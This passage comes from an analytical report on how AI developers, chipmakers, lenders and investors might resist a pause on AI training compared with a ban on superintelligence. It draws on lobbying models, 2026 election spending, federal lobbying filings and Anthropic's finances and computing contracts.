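Under Kang's formula, a lone opponent with the invented losses would spend about $43m against the pause and $378m against the ban, almost nine times as much, if each proposal had a 5 per cent chance of passing. That spending would lower the pause's chance only to 4.9 per cent and the ban's to 4.8 per cent. The budget thus rises more than the stake but barely changes the outcome, whereas in Tullock's first two rows it rises less than the stake and the outcome changes a lot. The invented losses are hundreds of times larger than those in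 Kang's data, and she warns against applying her results to other issues. Even so, her formula gives a reason to doubt that a bigger lobbying budget would by itself defeat a ban.

The calculation also shows why companies might ignore a ban that is unlikely to pass. In Kang's formula, a lone opponent's spending depends on its loss multiplied by the law's chance of passing. A ban with a 2 per cent chance would therefore attract about as much lobbying as a pause with a 10 per cent chance. Research that Kang cites, based on interviews about 98 policy issues, found that opponents often see little need to register disagreement with a proposal that is unlikely to pass. A muted response to the Sanders–Casar bill would therefore be weak evidence of how companies would respond to a ban that looked likely to pass.

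*State Policy and Lobbying in a Federal System* (Kim, Urpelainen and Yang, 2021) provides better evidence that stakes drive lobbying. It uses the lobbying records of all US electric utilities from 1998 to 2012, when a federal tax credit for renewable energy repeatedly came close to expiring. Some states already required renewable power, so the federal credit mattered less to lobbyists on either side there. When expiry approached, utilities in states without such rules became more likely to lobby than utilities in states with them. Their lobbying on unrelated topics did not change. The timing of the expiries was close to random, which makes it more plausible that the stakes caused the difference. But the result concerns only whether a utility lobbied, so it does not show how much more a company would spend if it faced five times the loss.

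Some evidence also suggests that lobbying by losers works better than Kang's averages indicate. A statistical study of the failed 2009 US climate bill found that lobbying by companies that expected to lose from it was significantly more effective, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. Investors seem to value lobbying too. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* finds that when Congress restricted lobbying through the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act of 2007, companies that lobbied lost 0.7 per cent of their value over three days and 1.4 per cent over 21 days, relative to what market movements would predict. However, share prices reflect only what investors believed lobbying was worth, and investors may have overrated it.

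Kang's small effects also apply only to policies that had already been written into a bill. She notes that lobbyists may keep other policies off the agenda, and that lobbying reports generally don't record this. Companies may have most of their influence over a ban on superintelligence, which few politicians have proposed, before there is a bill. The third premise is therefore hard to test with the available data.

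### Resistance before and after a limit becomes law

The comparison so far has covered efforts to stop a law from passing. After a law passes, companies can also try to repeal it, weaken it or keep it from being extended. A ban could provoke more resistance than a pause at first but less later.

The argument for this rests on how companies adapt. *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995) models a company that can work in either of two sectors, one of which is favoured by a government policy such as a subsidy, and that pays a cost each time it switches. Suppose the company earns $110m a year in the favoured sector while the policy is in force and $100m in the other, and pays $6m to switch (again, these figures are invented). Before moving to the favoured sector, the company would pay up to $4m for the policy, which is the extra $10m minus the cost of moving. After moving, it would pay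 up to $16m to keep the policy, because losing it would cost the company the extra $10m and another $6m to move back.

Under a ban, developers that gave up on superintelligence might similarly build products and sales teams around permitted AI. Superintelligence would make much of this worthless, so they would have a reason to defend the ban. *Policy Feedback and Interdependence in American Federalism* reports that rooftop solar power grew faster in US states with policies that favoured it, an early step in such a process because it left those states with more solar business to protect.

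The comparison with Coate and Morris is loose, though, because their company gains from the policy as soon as it moves, whereas a ban takes something away from a developer. A developer that still thinks it could build superintelligence and earn a fortune will want the ban repealed, however much it has invested in other products. Companies that never expected to build superintelligence and would lose customers to it are more likely to defend the ban.

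Before a ban passes, the same mechanism works against it. Current law lets developers train whatever they like, and they have already built data centres and hired researchers on that basis, so they have reason to defend that law. The longer a legislature waits, the more they will have invested. Coate and Morris also mention the psychological explanation that people may fight harder to keep what they regard as theirs than they would have fought to get it. Because frontier developers already train large models but do not yet sell superintelligence, they might resist a broad pause on training more fiercely than their losses alone would explain.

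Once a ban is in force, a company's interest in repeal depends on how quickly it could resume development. In the earlier case of a ban with a 5 per cent chance of repeal each year, immediate repeal would be worth $419bn to the invented company if it could restart at once, but only $238bn if it had dismissed its researchers and needed five years to rebuild. A company that had left the field permanently would gain nothing from repeal. New companies might lobby for it, however, especially if permitted research had made superintelligence cheaper to build.

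A pause gives companies a reason to stay ready. They can keep their researchers and chips, and they know when the next fight will come. US tax law offers plenty of evidence that expiry dates attract lobbyists. *Corporate Lobbying on Tax Extenders and the GE Loophole*, by the campaign group Americans for Tax Fairness, counted 1,359 lobbyists who worked on a package of expiring tax breaks between January 2011 and September 2013, equivalent to more than one in ten of the federal lobbyists registered in 2013. Roll Call's *Tax lobbying ramps up in third quarter ahead of elections* (2024) describes a similar rush before tax provisions were due to expire in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Targeted Tax Breaks Expire After Lawmaker Inaction* (2026) reported that when another group of tax breaks lapsed at the end of 2025, lobbyists began trying to revive them retroactively.

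Legislators may like temporary laws. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that these laws let members of Congress collect campaign contributions again each time one is about to expire. She quotes one member who, asked why Congress did not make the tax breaks permanent, answered, "Why, I’d lose all my friends!" Her evidence is partly anecdotal, and she acknowledges that legislators can also threaten to repeal permanent laws. She thinks that threat is weaker because a repeal has to pass both chambers and get the president's signature, while a temporary law expires if Congress does nothing.

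An expiry date would favour the industry in the case of a pause on AI. Companies want a tax break renewed, so they have to lobby when it is due to expire. They would want a pause to lapse, so its supporters would have to get an extension through Congress, and the industry could use the advantages that opponents of any new law enjoy. Under a permanent ban, companies would have to get a repeal through every stage of the legislative process, while the ban's supporters would need to block it at only one.

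The stakes could also be much higher at the end of a pause than at the start. With one year of a two-year pause left, ending it immediately would be worth only about $64bn to the invented company. But if Congress then considered another two years, the company would again stand to lose $120bn. If it expected the extension to become permanent, it would stand to lose the full $593bn and have as much reason to fight as it would against a ban. A legislature that chose a pause to avoid the industry's strongest resistance might face that resistance two years later, from companies that had kept their laboratories intact.

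The Sanders–Casar pause has no expiry date. It would end once a new department was staffed and had issued its rules, so after adoption companies would lobby for quick appointments and lenient rules. They would have little need to ask Congress for a repeal.

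## What the industry has spent on politics so far

Congress has never come close to banning superintelligence or pausing training, so most of the industry's political fights have been over much milder laws. Spending on those fights shows what companies and investors will pay to avoid extra duties and costs, but it is only weak evidence of what they would pay to stop a law that shut down their main business.

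### State safety laws and federal preemption

The first large fight was over California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered developers of models that cost more than $100m to train. It would have required them to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. After the bill was amended, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

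New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires the developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It does not pause or ban anything. Even so, Alex Bores, a state assembly member who co-wrote it, became the most prominent target of the industry's election spending in 2026.

Much of the industry wants a federal law that would override, or preempt, state laws like these. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. The Senate removed the provision. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a single national framework as the consistent demand behind the industry's election spending since then.

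The industry may now get a federal law it likes less. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting an AI bill called the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so such a bill now has better prospects.

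### The two election networks

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light federal regulation, launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25m (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also gave $25m.

Its main opponent, Public First, wants stricter regulation. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave it $1m. Anthropic has also given $40m to Public First Action, a non-profit in the same network, on condition that none of it goes to elections, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. The condition may matter less than it seems, since a gift for policy work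 can free other donors' money for campaigns.

People at frontier developers therefore gave money to both networks, which disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI. NDTV Profit describes both as enthusiastic promoters of the technology. Neither network's spending measures how hard the industry would fight a ban or a pause.

The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1m against him, and Public First spent about $15m for him. Bores, who wrote a safety law, came second to Micah Lasher, who had similar views on AI and also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's donors helped to keep Bores out of Congress, but it is not clear that their money decided the race, because his supporters spent almost twice as much.

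The victory also led some of Leading the Future's donors to stop giving. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped plans for a second $25m gift. He called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*).

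The network's largest bet on a competitive general-election race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8m supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. President Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Carson, of Public First, concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you", according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

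One Senate race can't establish that. Democrats gained at least 45 House seats and nine Senate seats, and Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* reports that only two of the 40 candidates Musk supported with at least $100,000 won. Graham might have lost by as much even if no AI company had existed. His loss does show that several million dollars of AI money was not enough to save a Republican in a bad year for the party.

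### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85 per cent) had won when NDTV Profit counted, with two races still uncalled. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 (59 per cent) won. On these figures, Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation, looks far more effective.

But Leading the Future chose many candidates who would have won anyway. It spent about $10m in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge analysed campaign finance records and independent race ratings a few days before the vote, and found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. As a hypothetical example, a network that backed 40 candidates who were certain to win and eight who each had a one-in-eight chance would expect 41 victories out of 48, even if its money didn't change any votes.

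Whether money appears to have favoured the winners can depend on whether one counts races or dollars. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, which covers outside spending by all groups in the 2026 congressional races, finds that the side with more money won 230 of 332 two-candidate general-election contests, or 69 per cent. Yet only 44 per cent of the dollars spent in the general election supported the winner, because some of the largest sums went to losing candidates. For AI money, the most competitive races are more informative than either measure, and Leading the Future did badly in them. It backed Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who, like Graham, lost. Flint and Buckhout had each received more than $500,000 in support.

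Spending on a safe seat can still make sense, because a network that backs the winner may gain access to a legislator who will vote on AI laws for years. Primaries also offer a chance to shape a candidate's views early. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future concentrated on primaries for such reasons and spent $27.38m on them.

Access to politicians doesn't guarantee their agreement. The network spent more than $2m on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and then supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, has called for federal guardrails. The 41 winners it backed therefore won't necessarily all vote against a pause. They may be more useful for delaying or weakening a bill, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after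 the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

### Reconciling the totals

Published totals for AI money in elections range from about $50m to more than $180m, mainly because they measure different things. The largest comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), which adds up donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups. That total includes money from Anthropic, so not all of it is spending against regulation.

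| Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over $180m | Gifts from AI companies and their leading donors to political groups, to September 2026 | Campaign Legal Center |
| $140m | Money that Leading the Future announced as committed | NDTV Profit |
| $79m | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $76m | Receipts of Leading the Future's main committee to 14 October | Libnanews |
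| Over $63m | Public First's spending, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| At least $54m | Leading the Future's spending | NDTV Profit |
| $50.7m | Both networks' spending in primaries | Sledge |

By 14 October, Leading the Future's main committee had received $75.98m and paid out $52.16m, leaving $23.82m, according to its filings with the Federal Election Commission, the agency that enforces campaign finance law. But $47m of the payments were transfers to other committees, and the main committee reported no direct election spending. Adding those transfers to what the other committees then spent on advertising would count the same dollars twice.

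The network has spent about $37m on primaries and the general election, about $17m less than the total of at least $54m that NDTV Profit gives without a breakdown. State contests such as Florida's, staff and general advertising could account for the difference. The spending records are also incomplete. Bot Mutiny, citing the Intercept analysis, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30m through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules.

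Public First's $63m figure is also hard to check. If the AI super PACs spent $79m on congressional seats and Leading the Future accounted for about $37m of that, at most $42m remains for Public First and smaller groups. The other $21m or so of Public First's figure presumably went to things the $79m tracker does not count, such as policy campaigns and overheads. Estimates for the Bores race also differ. Sledge's analysis puts the total at $21.3m, but the separate figures for the two networks add up to about $23m.

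### Federal lobbying

Companies must report every quarter what they spend on lobbying Congress and federal agencies. The advocacy group Tech Oversight Project lists first-quarter figures for 2026 compiled by the reform group Issue One. For the third quarter, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's spending, and *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026) gives figures from the filings of three other companies. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

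| Company | January–March 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Google | 4.1 (parent company Alphabet) | usually over 3 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.53 |

Google's entry in the last column is the level that UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* describes as regular for the company. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that Google spent about $6.5m on lobbying in the first half of the year, much as in previous years. The growth came from younger companies. In the same six months, Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending to $3.53m and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22m.

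POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5m, up 61 per cent on a year earlier. The three companies' own filings add up to $5.79m. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, since Nvidia reports under a tax-law definition of lobbying and the other two under the lobbying statute. That difference means the filings are not strictly comparable, but it doesn't fully explain POGO's higher total. By either count, spending appears to have grown rapidly from a low base.

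The filings list the topics a company lobbied on but not which side it took. Anthropic listed children's online safety, chip exports and a bill that would make data-centre developers pay the electricity costs that now fall on households. OpenAI discussed security tests for its most advanced models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors who share information. Companies might need such protection to coordinate a slowdown, so some lobbying could make a shared pause easier. Meta and Google, the largest spenders, have many other interests in Washington, and their totals would be high even if nobody had proposed any limit on AI.

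These figures also can't show how the industry responded to the Sanders–Casar bill, because its sponsors introduced it only a week before the quarter ended. Reports for the final quarter are due in January 2027, but a rise in spending would be hard to interpret because Democrats were preparing to take over Congress at the same time.

### Nvidia and the limits on chip exports

Nvidia's dispute with the government over exports is closer to a fight about a ban. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia has lost customers as a result. The company spent $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and almost $5m in 2025, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Infobae puts the 2025 figure at $6m. These figures are roughly eight or nine times the 2024 amount.

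Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also lobbied in person and built a close relationship with Trump. After months of this, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for buyers in China. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

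The episode fits the premise that larger losses bring more lobbying, and it suggests that access to a president can achieve more than a few million dollars in reported spending. But Nvidia was also growing very fast, and it lobbies on mobile networks, competition policy and quantum computing as well as exports, so not all of the increase was a response to the limits on China.

Officials can usually loosen or tighten export controls, as they did for the H200. But in November 2026 lawmakers circulated a revised AI OVERWATCH Act that would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Nvidia looked for Democratic lobbyists and outside lawyers. It also announced new compliance measures, including a requirement that some overseas cloud companies verify where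 its chips are.

This is a weak test of the claim that a permanent ban meets stronger resistance, because the threat of a ban was not the only thing that changed. Huang had briefly lost his job over a scandal that month and was about to testify before congressional committees, and Nvidia faced a new Congress whose leaders had promised to investigate it. The compliance measures are still relevant, because a company that expects a ban may offer to accept milder limits, which would appear as cooperation rather than lobbying expenditure. The proposed ban would also close only one national market, so Nvidia could continue to sell its best chips elsewhere.

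### Votes on data centres

On election day in November, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan, while NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict data-centre development. In an exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

Those results help explain why the election networks grew cautious. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, thinks the companies underestimated how much the public despises data centre construction, Sledge reports. After the June primary in New York, candidates who received money from the industry risked having it used against them.

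How companies respond to a local restriction is a weak guide to how they would respond to a national one. A developer that loses a vote in one city can often build in another, so it has limited reason to spend heavily on any single contest. The national moratorium that Sanders proposed in March would remove that option within the United States.

### How much more the industry could spend

These sums are tiny compared with the wealth behind them. Investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1trn each in September, according to Campaign Legal Center. The $180m in political gifts equals about 9 cents for every $1,000 of the two companies' combined value, and investors and executives gave much of it from their own fortunes. Nvidia was worth about $6trn in October, before losing roughly $1trn in a few days in November. At its third-quarter rate, Nvidia spends less than a fifth of a cent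 a year on lobbying for every $1,000 of its October value.

Valuations exaggerate what a company can spend on politics now, because they include profits expected in the 2030s. Revenue is a better guide. Anthropic spent about 0.02% of its revenue on lobbying in the first half of 2026. Under Kang's formula, the hypothetical company would spend $378m to oppose a ban. That is seven times the $54m total for Leading the Future, but Anthropic took in $378m about every four days.

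Other industries and donors have spent more on elections. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166m in the same election, about three times as much as Leading the Future, the AI network. Leading the Future finished with just over $20m unspent, so it probably held back more because of the public's mood than because of its budget.

If that is right, a threatened ban might draw much less extra election money than the companies' wealth suggests. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and OpenAI employees had already made one large gift awkward for the company's president. But those judgements concern contests over safety plans and federal standards. Donors who stayed out of such fights might accept the embarrassment if they thought Congress was about to forbid superintelligence, and companies could spend the money on lobbyists and lawsuits,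 which attract less attention than television advertisements. Leading the Future has said it will spend again in 2028. In none of its contests so far have the same companies faced both a ban and a pause that were likely to pass, so there is no figure for how much more money a ban would draw than a pause.

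## How exposure differs among developers, chipmakers and investors

The companies and donors behind these campaigns have different things to lose. Some companies would suffer most from two years without new products, and others from lower profits in the 2030s. A lender would mainly care whether its borrowers could still repay their loans.

### Anthropic's income

Anthropic's prospectus, amended on 2 November, gives an unusually detailed view of a frontier developer's finances. The company took in $33.2bn in the first nine months of the year, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). About $17bn of that came in the third quarter, an annual rate of $68bn.

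Most of the growth came from customers who pay by usage and can leave at any time. Losing any one of them would do little harm, because the five largest together account for about a quarter of revenue and no customer accounts for more than a tenth.

Anthropic had to do without its newest models for a few weeks in 2026, somewhat as it would in a pause. In June the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It restored them in early July. Revenue for April to June still more than doubled from the previous quarter, to $11.6bn.

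Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* reports that growth then slowed to 47 per cent in the third quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to competition, saying that OpenAI's Astra impressed customers while several of Anthropic's models disappointed them. The June suspension was short and left other Claude models on sale, so it is a poor guide to the effects of a two-year pause. But if Mowshowitz is right, falling behind a rival hurts Anthropic more than a pause that applies to both companies.

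### What Anthropic owes for computing

A pause would be more dangerous for Anthropic because it has multi-year contracts to pay for computing capacity. The November amendment put its contractual obligations at $895.4bn. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that this figure excludes another $150bn to $175bn it may pay under arrangements without fixed amounts. About $70bn falls due within 12 months.

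Tom's Hardware compiled the terms of the largest contracts from the October version.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2bn | Five years from delivery | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5bn | July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
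| Amazon | At least $110bn | April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | 2033 | In a few cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3bn | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda cannot secure a building in time |

If Anthropic no longer needs the capacity it has contracted for, the loss falls on whichever party cannot leave the contract. Anthropic would bear the loss under its Amazon contract, because it must pay Amazon the difference if it uses less than $110bn of services by 2036, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. The supplier would bear most of the loss under the contract with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1bn a month once all the capacity is ready, according to Hindustan Times'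 *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. After early 2027, Anthropic could end the contract by making three more monthly payments, or about $9.3bn.

The Amazon terms are more typical. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, an earlier draft of the prospectus listed $518bn of planned spending with six partners, and Anthropic described about 80 per cent of it as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. None of the exits Tom's Hardware lists covers a legal limit on training. Courts sometimes excuse a company from a contract that a new law has made pointless, but Anthropic would probably struggle to win that argument because it could still lawfully use the chips to serve customers.

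Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103bn a year once suppliers have delivered everything. If a pause froze Anthropic's revenue at $68bn a year at that point, those deals alone would cost $35bn a year more than the company took in. Cancelling the SpaceXAI contract would save about $37bn a year and close that gap, but Anthropic would still have to pay its staff, its smaller suppliers, and the marketing costs and partner fees that took about 19% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

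Anthropic can afford losses of that size for some time because of its share sale. On 18 November it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. The sale raised $81bn, and business partners bought another $26bn of shares privately, which left the company with about $230bn in cash, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

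AP's *Anthropic shares open for trading at $111.50* suggests that the company will quickly run out of cash unless it raises more soon. That is plausible if Anthropic carries out all its plans, but in a pause it could cancel much of the spending that isn't yet under contract. A shortfall of $35bn a year would take more than six years to use up $230bn, so Anthropic would probably survive a two-year pause, though it would be expensive.

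Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, however, rose from about $55bn at the end of 2025 to $265.6bn by mid-2026, and it has since signed about $245bn more, including leases. In the invented example, fixed bills nearly doubled the cost of a two-year pause but added only a quarter to the cost of a ban. Each new contract that Anthropic cannot cancel therefore gives it more reason to oppose a pause.

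A ban on superintelligence alone would cause no such shortage of cash, because Anthropic could use all this capacity to train and run permitted models, but it could lower the company's share price. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.4trn. Its existing income was worth $232bn based on first-half figures, but would be worth about $480bn at the third-quarter pace, or roughly a third of the company's value. As Anthropic earns more from permitted products, a ban would threaten a smaller share of its value, unless investors' hopes for superintelligence rise just as fast.

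### Anthropic's reliance on AI that builds AI

If a ban also covered AI that builds AI, the harm to Anthropic would depend on the ban's exact wording. Anthropic told investors that its models already write "a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of its research (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* adds that the company may soon reach its internal threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", although it has not found that any current model crosses it. Anthropic does not currently expect that Claude could safely design its successors without meaningful human oversight.

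A ban on fully autonomous design of new models would forbid something Anthropic says it can't yet do safely. A broader ban on any substantial use of AI in AI research would disrupt its daily work immediately. The company would have to hire people to do what its models do now or work more slowly, and the products the law still permitted would suffer too. The broader ban could cost Anthropic about as much in its first year as a pause would.

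Anthropic's prospectus has about 94 pages on risks, by Nolan's count, and government action is prominent among them. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for all lawful purposes. The defence department also labelled the company a risk to national security. Anthropic warned that the order and the label could cost it revenue, and that restrictions like those of June could return. Companies list remote risks partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so readers can't tell from the warnings how likely Anthropic thinks a ban or a pause is.

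Some of the warnings concern losses that could occur without any new limit. The company says an AI catastrophe might do so much damage that the whole insurance industry could not cover it. Shareholders could lose everything, so a limit that made a catastrophe less likely would protect part of their investment.

### Companies with one product and companies with many

Some developers have no current models to earn revenue from. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced at its launch that its only goal and product was a safe superintelligence. A permanent ban would forbid that product, and the company would lose nearly all its value unless it changed its plans.

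A pause could have the same effect on a company like this, because it depends on its investors' money until it has something to sell. A company with $3bn in the bank that spends $1bn a year (these figures are also invented) would have one year left to finish its work after a two-year pause, unless it cut its costs. A four-year pause would outlast its money. It could try to raise more, but only from investors who trusted the government to end the pause. The formula that made a ban 4.9 times as costly as a two-year pause assumes that the company survives the pause.

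Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft are in the opposite position because all three earn large incomes from other businesses. Each also invests in Anthropic, rents it computing capacity, sells its models to cloud customers and develops competing models. Mint reports that 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their cloud services. Anthropic warned investors that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

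Amazon's interests as an investor and as a supplier can conflict. It has invested $13bn in Anthropic since 2023 and may own no more than 12 per cent of the company. A pause would reduce the value of that stake, but Anthropic would still owe Amazon at least $110bn for computing capacity. As long as Anthropic could pay, Amazon's only loss as a supplier would be income from capacity that Anthropic might have rented above that minimum. A ban on superintelligence would reduce the stake's value further but probably not affect the rental income.

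Diversified companies would thus lose a smaller share of their value than Anthropic under either limit, but they would not necessarily lobby less. In Tullock's model, spending depends on the dollars at stake, and 2 per cent of a company worth $4trn is $80bn. Still, a chief executive might treat the law as less urgent if the company could survive it.

### Chipmakers and their suppliers

Nvidia earns most of its revenue from chips for data centres. Its customers keep those chips for years, so its sales depend more on how fast they expand their data centres than on how much computing they already do. A modest slowdown in expansion can therefore cause a large fall in orders.

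Suppose the world's data centres hold 150 units of computing capacity. Their owners plan to add 50 per cent this year and to replace a fifth of their old chips, so they order 75 units for growth and 30 as replacements, 105 in all. If they reduce planned growth to 30 per cent, they order 45 units for growth and the same 30 replacements, 75 in all. Total capacity ends the year 13 per cent below the original plan, but chip orders are 29 per cent below it. If growth stops, orders fall by 71 per cent even though capacity stays at 150 units.

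The effect is even larger for companies such as ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials, which make the machines that chip factories use. If the factories produced 70 units last year, they need new machines to make another 35 under the original plan but only another 5 under the slower one, so purchases of machines for expansion fall by 86 per cent.

Under a pause on training, data centres would still expand to serve customers, though perhaps much more slowly. A ban on superintelligence would probably reduce growth by less but for longer. If it lowered annual growth from 50 to 45 per cent, chip orders in the example would be 7 per cent lower in the first year and fall further behind the plan each year after. A chipmaker that had already paid for two years of supplies might fear the sudden drop from a pause more, even if it would eventually lose more sales under the ban.

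Anthropic's contracts leave Nvidia more exposed than Google or Broadcom. SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda provide Anthropic with Nvidia chips under contracts worth up to about $251bn in total. Nearly half of that is the SpaceXAI agreement, which Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice. The contracts for Google's own chips do not include this option. Nvidia would not have to refund the chips SpaceXAI had already bought, so it would lose sales only if SpaceXAI later ordered fewer.

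Chipmakers also own shares in their customers. Nvidia and AMD took part in Anthropic's private share sale. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5bn of Anthropic stock and to supply computing capacity that should bring in more than $20bn. When the data-centre company CoreWeave listed in March 2025, Nvidia ordered about $250m of its shares, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Whipsaws After Heavily Downsized $1.5 Billion IPO*. CoreWeave's chief executive said the sale would not have closed without Nvidia. A limit that hurt these customers would reduce both a chipmaker's orders and the value of its stakes in them.

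### Data-centre owners, lenders and venture funds

Data-centre owners often depend on very few tenants. Two customers, including Microsoft, provided more than three quarters of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that TeraWulf, another owner, has leased about 401 megawatts of capacity at a Kentucky campus to Anthropic for 20 years, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. A lease that long would outlast almost any pause, provided the tenant kept paying.

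Lenders worry about the tenant's ability to pay because they receive only the agreed interest and their money back, even if superintelligence makes AI enormously profitable. Suppose a data centre collects $1.5bn a year in rent and owes its lenders $1.2bn a year. A ban that permanently reduced the rent by 15 per cent would cut the owner's annual profit from $300m to $75m, but the lenders would still receive every payment. They would prefer that ban to a pause during which the tenant paid nothing for a year, because the owner would then have to find $1.2bn, four years of its usual profit, or default.

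Other companies sometimes take on this risk. One investment vehicle with about $35bn of debt bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Broadcom has guaranteed $29bn of that debt. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would have to cover most of the lenders' losses. A chip company could therefore have as strong a reason as any bank to oppose a long interruption, but an outsider would have to read several companies' filings to discover this.

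Venture funds have the least time to wait. A typical fund must return its investors' money after about ten years, unless they agree to extend its life. Such a fund might expect to sell a stake in an AI company for $1bn in three years and have to close a year later. At a 25 per cent discount rate, the stake is worth $512m today. If a two-year pause delayed the sale to year five and the fund could wait, the stake would be worth $328m today, a loss of 36 per cent. But the fund has to sell in year four. A buyer who also wanted a 25 per cent return would pay at most $800m then, and might pay only $560m if the fund had no alternative. At $560m, the fund's loss would be 55 per cent.

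A fund in that position has more reason to fight a pause than a pension fund that can hold shares for decades. A listing helps the fund because it can sell its shares on the public market once the restrictions on early shareholders end. Anthropic's prospectus sets out about 23 possible dates or events that would release shares from those restrictions. OpenAI's early investors must wait longer because the company has put off its listing until 2027.

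### The sell-off of 14 September 2026

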